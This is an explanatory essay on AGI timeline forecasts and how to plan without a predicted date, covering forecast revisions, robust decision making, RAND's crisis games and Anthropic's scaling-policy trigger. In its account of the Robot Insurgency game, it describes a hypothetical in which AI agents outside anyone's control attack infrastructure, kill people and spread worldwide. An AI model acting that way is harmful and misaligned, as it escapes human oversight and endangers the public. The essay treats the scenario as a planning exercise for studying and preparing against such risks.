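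In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), which points to the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places at the end of 2027, would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the two milestones at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

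In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase comes from new results. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion by then. But Lifland and colleagues had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. The figures also depend on the method of averaging. The February figure averaged over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% using the median.

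The scenario was less accurate on politics and public opinion. In it, China merges its AI projects and makes them a national priority by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

*AI 2027* described a particularly likely course of events, and its authors' median dates were later, so a pace below 100% does not by itself show that they were too optimistic. In 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. Progress at about a third of the scenario's pace would have reached that milestone in 2030. By that comparison, AI has advanced faster than he expected.

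### How the authors revised their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions. To follow the changes we have to stay with one milestone, since a forecast for automated coding will nearly always be earlier than one for AGI. These are their medians for the Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project's April update and the August one:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
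|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Before that, Lifland had moved his forecast later, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the Automated Coder. Because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone, the real change was probably more than two years. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI had also moved from 2028 to December 2030 before he began moving it earlier.

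The August dates aren't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones. That month, Lifland and colleagues decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Their supporting material had implied that their forecasts allowed for regulation and other deliberate delays, though some of them had not. For any author who had been allowing for delays, this change alone would have made the forecast date earlier.

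Three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred the 1.7-fold AI speedup, which had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. An unlikely event may have occurred, but it is also possible that the estimate is too high or that the model was overconfident. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's share of the speedup would be about 1.2-fold, which is much easier to reconcile with the model's forecast. If the model was overconfident, the dates it now produces deserve less confidence too.

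### What revisions prove

A forecaster who never changed their dates during the past two years would have had to ignore a great deal of news, yet those who do change them are often mocked. Revisions become suspicious when other people can predict them. If Kokotajlo gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance now but expects to give it 60% next month, he should say 60% today.

This test works for the probability of AGI by a fixed date but not for medians, because a median can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster makes no mistake. With p at 1/300, Davidson's formula applied in 1956 gives even odds of AGI by 2255. Applied at the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the same formula gives even odds by 2395, which is 140 years later. A forecaster whose median slips a little each year may therefore be updating correctly.

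Large revisions can be tested as well. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave top-expert-dominating AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028. By November he and his colleagues gave it 35–65%. Take 50% as a round figure. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% should climb to 50% at most one time in five, because half of the events that reach 50% go on to happen, and only 10% are supposed to happen in total. So either this was a fairly unusual year or one of the two numbers was poor. (The change in what the authors were forecasting may account for part of the gap.)

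A long run of revisions in one direction is a better sign of bias, because it suggests that forecasters give each piece of news too little weight and have to catch up later. If revisions are equally likely to go earlier or later, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16. The AI Futures Project has made three revisions in 2026, all to earlier dates, and three in a row would go the same way by chance one time in four. Its 2025 revisions went later, so its record shows no long run in one direction.

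Sarma and colleagues find more of a trend across the whole field, since surveys, crowd forecasts and computing models have all shifted to earlier dates over five years. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, but it does so less than it would if the methods were independent, because the people using them are all watching the same AI systems improve. In November, Mowshowitz described many people reconsidering their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR's estimate turns out to be wrong, many of those forecasts will have to move back at the same time.

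## Why a date is harder to establish than a reason to prepare

Someone who had tied a plan to the AI Futures Project's dates would have had to rewrite it three times in 2026. Sarma and colleagues would have planners drop the question "when will AGI arrive?" and ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They compare AGI to the contingencies that defense planners already deal with. Planners may argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they don't wait to agree on a probability before working out how to respond. (The review's machine-drafted, author-checked text is less of a worry for an argument, which readers can test for themselves, than it was for the definitions.)

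Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. To name a date, a forecaster needs an agreed threshold for AGI, a rate of progress, a way to tell how far today's measurements are from the threshold, and a guess about what people will do in the meantime.
2. To choose a preparation, a planner needs only to rank the options on each of the credible dates.
3. For many options, the ranking is the same on all of those dates.

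A planner can decide whether to take options of that kind from evidence too weak to support a date. How much this helps depends on how many such options there are.

### What it takes to name a date

Measurements alone don't give a date, because someone has to decide what reading would count as AGI. The AI Futures Project's time-horizon and uplift thresholds for an Automated Coder are such judgments, and Kokotajlo cut one of the thresholds by two-thirds because a single model had impressed him.

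The threshold is hard to set partly because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, so no single scale measures its progress. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to build one from the theory behind human intelligence tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, the scale divides general intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, with GPT-4 scoring 27% and GPT-5 scoring 57%.

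If the score kept rising at the pace it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out about 29 months apart, it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the total doesn't show the serious deficits that Hendrycks and colleagues also found in basic areas such as long-term memory. If the ten areas count equally, a system that is perfect in nine and has no long-term memory scores 90%, and so does a system that scores 90% in all ten. The system without memory may need an idea that nobody has had yet, while the other may need only a little more of the same training.

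Sarma and colleagues think AGI is still a meaningful threshold despite this unevenness. If AGI means matching human experts at every task, an uneven system hasn't reached it yet. But unevenness makes it hard to judge how close a system is. A system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

#### No past cases

Insurers can learn from past floods, but AGI forecasters have no past cases that could make up for a poor scale. Timing is also hard to predict even for events that have happened before. In *Driving in the Dark*, a paper on US defense planning, Danzig (2011) wrote, "Temporal prediction is harder than substantive prediction." A handful of investors foresaw the collapse in American house prices but still got into difficulty because they couldn't tell when it would come. Europeans had discussed the possibility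 of a great war for decades before 1914, yet investors failed to anticipate it even weeks beforehand. The historian Niall Ferguson found no significant drop in bond prices in the weeks after Archduke Ferdinand's assassination.

Two examples don't establish a rule, and some of Danzig's other evidence is selective. He lists six developments that American defense planners failed to anticipate in 1990, including the breakup of the Soviet Union and the September 11 attacks, but leaves out the forecasts that came true. Danzig himself makes the same complaint about Winston Churchill's reputation for foresight, since people remember his warnings about Germany and overlook what he expected from Gallipoli. Danzig also cites a study by Philip Tetlock that avoids this problem because Tetlock scored all the answers. Tetlock put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts over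 15 years, and found few signs that expertise improved on simple extrapolation. But his finding is about forecasting in general, and doesn't show that timing is the harder part to predict.

Anyone who says that AGI will arrive in 2030 has to be right both that it will arrive and about the year. A dated forecast therefore can't be more likely to come true than the same forecast without a date.

### Forecasts that change what happens

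Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady pace. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a schedule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies, investors and governments planned years of research around those roadmaps. Moore later called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the trend would fall behind.

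Belief in Moore's law made it more accurate, but belief in an AGI forecast could make the forecast either more or less accurate. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talent, which may speed its arrival, but it also alarms people, including some forecasters, who may then try to slow development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that six authors at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted the plan, the group's early dates would look badly wrong, though strictly they apply only to a world without a slowdown.

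Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and are not fixed like those of rolling "grim cosmic dice." The date AGI arrives depends on such choices too. In November, his company, Anthropic, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted it to. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend.

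A six-week delay to one model doesn't make AGI six weeks later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continued while the training run waited. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He also modelled rules that would make a developer wait before using a new model to help build the next one:

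| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up while AI is speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| A 60–90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |

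The 14-day wait has several times the effect of a six-week delay, even though it sounds much milder, because it applies to model after model and slows the research itself. So a forecaster could have correctly predicted that a leading company would hold back its next model for six weeks and still have been wrong about how this would affect the date. The figure of two to three days also covers only the training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

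Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since Amodei is describing how the delay affects Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is estimating how it affects when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic didn't need either number to justify the decision, because it judged that its security and alignment weren't yet good enough for the model it was about to train. That would be a good reason to wait across a wide range of possible dates for AGI.

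### When forecasters can agree on a preparation

Suppose a measure prevents a loss of 20 if AGI arrives within five years, and does nothing otherwise. The units could be billions of dollars. If p is the chance that AGI arrives in that time and c is the cost of the measure, it is worth buying on average when

20 × p > c, or p > c / 20

Take one forecaster who puts p at 20% and another who puts it at 90%:

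| Cost | Pays if the chance is above | Forecaster at 20% | Forecaster at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | gains 3 | gains 17 |
| 8 | 40% | loses 4 | gains 10 |

Both should buy at a cost of 1, so their disagreement about the date doesn't affect what either should do. At a cost of 8, only one of them should buy, so the date is worth arguing about.

In an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord calls this irresponsible. A 20% chance easily justifies an evacuation plan, though it might not justify moving the town.

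Most forecasts are high enough to justify the cheap measure. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a demanding definition of AGI, gave it roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Spread evenly, that is nearly 8% within five years, though it would be less if they expect most of the chance to come later. Someone who relied only on Davidson's base rate, with his central starting value of 1/300, would put the chance at 1.3% and should turn down even the cheap measure.

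#### Why agreement has become easier

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has pointed out how much the dispute over timelines has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought AGI might come within ten or twenty years, and that preparing could take just as long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next thirty. In 2016, arguing for a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 took an 8,500-word blog post. It made sense then to disagree about whether to prepare at all.

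According to Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, industry leaders and traditional sceptics now all forecast advanced AI in about three to twenty years. The sceptics now give the dates that used to be the reason for starting to prepare early.

Some forecasts fall outside that range, including the expert panel's median of 2050. One reader objected that timelines have shortened mainly in tech circles, and described a roomful of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. Anyone as confident as those physicists will be below the 5% line, so the argument gives them no reason to spend anything.

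#### When there isn't money for everything

The calculation so far assumes that a planner can buy every measure that is worth its cost. Suppose there is a second measure, such as founding a new research field, that also costs 1. It prevents a loss of 15, but only if AGI takes longer than five years:

| | Measure for early AGI | Measure for later AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster at 20% | gains 3 | gains 11 |
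| Forecaster at 90% | gains 17 | gains 0.5 |

Both forecasters think both measures are worth buying, but if they can afford only one, they choose differently, even though both are cheap. It is easier to agree that something is worth doing than to agree on what to do first, and people with limited money or career time need to agree on what to do first.

One reply to Forethought's essay argues that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because early arrival is riskier and work aimed at it is easier to target, since less will have changed by then. In the example, greater risk would raise the loss that the early measure prevents. If that loss were 100 instead of 20, the forecaster at 20% would gain 19 from the measure and would choose it too. Two people who disagree about dates can therefore still agree on priorities if they both think early arrival would be much worse. They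 would then need to agree on how much worse, and there is no more data on that than on the date.

### What preparing still has to predict

Planners can also prepare in time but for the wrong threat. Danzig describes how the US military designed its armored vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then had to use them in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank burned more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily deliver, and roadside bombs seriously endangered tanks and, even more so, armored personnel carriers. Systems for detecting a biological attack search the air for a short list of known pathogens, but advances in biotechnology let attackers modify those pathogens or make new ones. Knowing the date of the war or the attack would not have fixed either problem.

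Preparing for AGI requires some idea of what kind of AI will arrive and who will control it. Ord thinks that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the US president, leading companies and main technologies will probably be much the same as now. By 2035, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading companies, and China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

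Some measures that help if AGI comes soon could even do harm if it comes later. US export controls deny China advanced chips, which gives the United States an advantage if AGI comes soon. But Ord points out that by 2035 the controls will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may have helped it get ahead. So whether export controls are better than doing nothing may depend on when AGI arrives, contrary to the third premise. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. That is evidence against a fixed ranking of whole strategies, though some individual measures could still appear in all of them.

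Some preparations need much less foresight than others. Danzig describes a vaccine program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that showed it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. The program doesn't have to guess which virus will appear, though it still assumes that a vaccine can stop the threat. The nearest equivalent for AI is the ability to test any new model for dangerous capabilities, which Sarma and colleagues prefer to bets on particular technical designs.

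The difficulty of preparing also depends on when AGI arrives. Planners know most about what to prepare for if it comes soon, but then they have the least time to prepare. A later arrival would leave time for large projects, though planners can only guess what those should look like.

#### When the work is harder than the question

Very little evidence about dates is enough to justify research on alignment, but the research itself may be difficult. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks of AI very small if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help.

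People who disagree about whether there is enough time to prepare for AGI can be disagreeing about how long alignment research will take, which is as hard to forecast as AGI itself. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as a solution, there are no past cases to compare, and the pace depends on how many people work on it and how much AI helps them. A planner can decide to start without knowing when AGI will arrive or when the research will be finished, but needs both dates to know whether the work will be done in time.

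Knowing the date wouldn't necessarily settle what to do, either. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He sees the driver's ignorance of where the edge is as a reason to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after learning that Anthropic would wait only 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research.

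Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. All three writers take seriously the possibility that the danger is close. Much of their disagreement would remain even if they knew the exact date, because they differ on whether a pause could hold and how China would respond. The argument from robust rankings doesn't resolve those differences, since it only removes the need for evidence about timing.

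### Preparations that come too late

Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues accept that if those leaders are right, many of the preparations in their review won't be ready in time. Unemployment insurance and retraining programs, for example, need years of legislative and administrative work before they can handle a sudden loss of jobs.

Suppose the measure against early AGI takes three years to put in place, so that it helps only if AGI arrives in the fourth or fifth year. The forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance within five years might put 60% on the first three, which leaves 30% for the last two. The forecaster at 20% might put 5% on the first three, which leaves 15%. At a cost of 1, they gain 5 and 2 respectively, so both should still buy the measure. At a cost of 8, they lose 2 and 5, so the first forecaster now turns it down too.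 If the first forecaster had put 87% on the first three years, only 3% would be left, and the measure would not be worth buying even at a cost of 1.

Ord thinks that people who work on AI risk reject slow projects too readily. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so he guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to have an effect would still be the best one about half the time. The AI Futures Project's November estimate gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If that estimate is right, the book would keep at most 65% of its value, and perhaps less than 35%. At 35%, it would have to be about three times as good as the best quick project to be worth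 writing.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should begin immediately with whatever they can finish quickly. That is sensible for hiring technical experts or testing models, which are useful in any case. But hasty regulation can do much more harm than it appears to. Compliance expenses favour large companies over small ones, badly written rules may block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that regulation prevents. A rule that seems to do 1 unit of harm may really do 8, in which case the disagreement about the date between the forecasters at 20% and 90% matters again.

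## Planning methods that do not need a date

Planners in other fields often have to commit money before they know what they are preparing for, and some of their methods work without a predicted date. The best developed is robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for policies whose effects last for decades. They asked which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than asking what the long-term future will bring.

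The method was designed for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system they are planning for works, how likely its possible futures are, or how good or bad each would be. People who plan for AGI disagree about all three. They dispute whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips, how likely AGI is to arrive by any given year, and whether falling behind China would be worse than a higher risk of an accident.

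### How robust decision making works

Planners begin by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they could take, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. A computer model usually represents these relationships. Planners run the model on hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions and look for what the plan's failures have in common. Then they change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

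*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan on 200 sets of assumptions. It counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

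The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The failures mostly had three things in common: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of the rain seeped into the region's aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The plan was vulnerable only when all three happened together. RAND then tested revised plans:

| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan as written | About 120 |
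| The same plan, checked every five years and corrected if the gap between supply and demand grew too large | About 30 |
| The checks, plus more recycling and more water stored for dry years | 25 |

Checking and correcting the plan removed about three-quarters of the failures without changing anything the agency would do at the start. The agency chose the last plan in the table. It could have avoided nearly all the failures by making every proposed improvement at once, but that would have been much harder to carry out. (The counts aren't probabilities. The 200 futures cover a range of assumptions, so 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing.)

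The method can also show that a disputed forecast matters less than people think. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would cover none, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption, it saved money. Members who disagreed about the risk of an attack could therefore agree to renew the guarantee, and Congress did renew it.

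For AGI, the list of relationships is the hardest to write. The water agency had a model of its rivers and aquifers, but nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing rule, for example, would change what happens after AGI arrives. The method allows planners to run several rival models, but none will include a surprise that no modeler imagined. Planners can still ask where a plan fails and what the failures have in common, but they should put less trust in the number of failures.

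### Adaptive pathways and the timing of triggers

The water agency's five-yearly checks are a simple kind of adaptive plan. A fuller version, called adaptive pathways, maps out a sequence of actions, including how long each will be good enough and which options it will leave open. Planners choose signposts, which are trends to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they will start the next action, so the plan needs no dates.

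Five years is much too long between checks on AI. A planner who started a five-year cycle when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would not reach the first check until November 2027. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If the signpost grows exponentially, then

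trigger = level at which the response must be ready / 2^(time needed to respond / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants new rules in force by the time AI can complete software tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, and the rules take 18 months to write and pass. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in those 18 months. The government therefore has to start writing the rules when AI can complete tasks that take a person about 88 hours, or two working weeks. If the doubling time is seven months, the government can wait until AI can complete tasks that take a person about two months.

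If the government expects the slower doubling time and sets the trigger at two-month tasks, but the faster pace continues, AI will reach one-year tasks about ten months after the trigger, nearly eight months before the rules are ready. A plan with triggers therefore doesn't need a date for AGI, but it does need a forecast of how quickly AI will improve over the next year or two. Forecasters can at least check that kind of forecast soon enough to learn from it.

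### Comparing plans by regret

One way to choose a plan without assigning probabilities is to compare regret. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best option in that future. Planners find each option's largest regret, then choose the option for which it is smallest. The payoffs in this table are an illustration, with the regret in brackets:

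| Option | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 8 (0) | 5 (1) | 1 (6) | 6 |
| Wait | 0 (8) | 4 (2) | 7 (0) | 8 |
| Build capacity and act on triggers | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (1) | 2 |

Acting fully now is best if AGI arrives in 2028, but most of the effort is wasted if it arrives in 2050. Waiting is best if AGI arrives in 2050 but does badly if it arrives in 2028. Building capacity and acting on triggers is best only for 2035, but its largest regret, meaning the most it falls short of the best option for any of these dates, is 2, the lowest of the three options.

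That result depends on the triggers working. If they fire too late in 2028, the third option's payoff in that year might be 1 instead of 6. Its largest regret would then be 7, and acting fully now would be the better choice because its largest regret is 6. The third option stays ahead under this rule only if its 2028 payoff is above 2, which could happen even if the triggers work fairly badly, but not if they fail almost completely.

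The result also depends on which dates planners include. If they remove 2050 from the table because they don't consider it credible, the largest regret from acting now drops to 1, and acting now beats the triggers even if the triggers work perfectly. The rule uses no probabilities, but deciding which dates to include is itself a forecast. A planner who includes every conceivable date may end up devoting resources to protection against very unlikely ones. Lempert, Popper and Bankes avoid some of this problem by looking for reasonable performance across many futures, so a single extreme case doesn't have to decide the result.

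### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

Planners can also rehearse a crisis without knowing when it will come. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* why RAND does this with its "Day After AGI" games. They think AGI's effects could be so large and hard to foresee that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance, and it can practise for those crises.

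A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the usual version, they act as the president's senior national security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second half, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and advise the president again. Notetakers record the judgments the advice depended on and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

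In the game Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Before they knew this, their advice depended on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They thought it would be very hard to keep both options open.

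The players' wish lists depended much less on who had caused the crisis. They wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, a faster way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. All of these have to be in place before the crisis begins.

*Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of another game, Two Moonshots. In the game, China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended in turn on how they defined AGI. Players who expected the first country to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response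 that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

The players needed to know whether the company's and China's technical claims were true, whatever strategy toward China they preferred. A government that can test such claims is therefore better prepared, whichever strategy it chooses.

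Girven, who works on the games, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, when the first of these reports came out. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a later game, Viral Uplift, in which the proposals again included monitoring and early warning, this time for biological threats.

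The games are better for finding gaps in a plan than for working out how to fill them, because nobody tests whether the tools on the wish lists would work. RAND also invites people who already know about AI or national security. Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government staff or senior officials, and the rest were analysts. The games also include an assumption about timing, since they are set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics otherwise much as they are today. This makes them practice for an early crisis, and a crisis in 2045 might involve different companies, weapons and alliances.

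### Matching the response to the evidence

Different policies can wait for different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues divide them roughly as follows:

| Policy | What should prompt a response | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A demonstrated dangerous capability, even in an unreleased model | Access to unreleased models and people able to test them |
| Jobs and education | Measured changes in employment, wages or productivity | Funding, retraining capacity, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |
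| Research, computing infrastructure and training experts | No trigger, because the work should continue steadily | Stable funding |

Security policy still relies partly on dates, because officials can't wait until a dangerous model is on sale to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing laboratory too early does much less harm than meeting a dangerous capability unprepared. Officials also have to judge whether other obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, would stop an attacker from using the model.

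Research programs and training courses take years to produce results. A government that cuts their funding whenever forecasts move later, and restores it when they move earlier, will lose experts during the cuts and struggle to replace them. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so a budget that followed them would have been cut and then restored within a year.

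Waiting for evidence is riskiest in labor policy. Suppose a retraining program takes three years to set up and the government begins when job losses first appear in the statistics. The program will be running for the last seven years if the losses are spread over ten, but it will open after they are over if they all happen within two. Even a program that is ready on time may not help if AI is taking over most cognitive work at once, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the wait-and-see approach assumes disruption will take years.

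#### When striking results change nothing

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first event arguably happened within months, when AI agents completed weeks-long tasks in METR's MirrorCode test by rebuilding existing programs. Planners who had adopted this criterion would have had to decide whether rebuilding an existing program counts as a project.

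Other indicators have also moved quickly. Early in 2026, RAND's review listed the mathematics test FrontierMath among the benchmarks where AI was still well below experts. By September, AI had nearly mastered it. If nobody has agreed beforehand what a high score would mean, people can dismiss it as showing only that AI does well on that test.

Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems had already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these results. They conclude that planners should be wary of "trip wires", thresholds that automatically set off a response. Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their importance once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to guide regular reviews.

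But officials can ignore a review as easily as they ignored the exam results. A reasonable compromise is to fix in advance who must meet, how soon, and what evidence they will receive, but to leave the decision itself open. For measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing, an automatic response is less risky and saves time.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a trigger for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for the trigger. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research,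 rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The company and outsiders assessed the threshold several times within about a week:

| Date in November | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 2 | Anthropic tells potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 6 | Cotra, having read METR's assessment that progress had roughly doubled, concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
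| 9 | In the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

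The trigger worked in one respect, since the company and an informed outsider reached the same conclusion within days. But METR estimates that the faster progress began in October 2025. A company that improves its models at double speed for a year makes as much progress as it used to make in two, so a trigger that waits for a year of measurements fires very late. Including expected progress lets the company act sooner, but makes the trigger partly a forecast again. Outsiders also can't fully check the second condition because of Anthropic's redactions.

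In a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, 杨 (2026) writes that Anthropic told investors on 2 November it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It also said it was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still the latest one listed.

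Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and 14-day wait at the end of November. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay, so it isn't clear how much the threshold had to do with it. Anthropic accepted this short delay on its own, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's October filing that it would not do so. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also claimed in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

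A company has a strong reason to choose a mild response when it sets its own trigger, judges whether it has crossed that trigger, and pays for the response itself. An outside body with access to the same evidence could make that judgment instead. METR came close to that role in this case, but it had no power to require anything.

### Resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm from AI and recovering from it. This approach relies less on spotting the right moment to act. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few organizations, because such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the companies that still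 have it.

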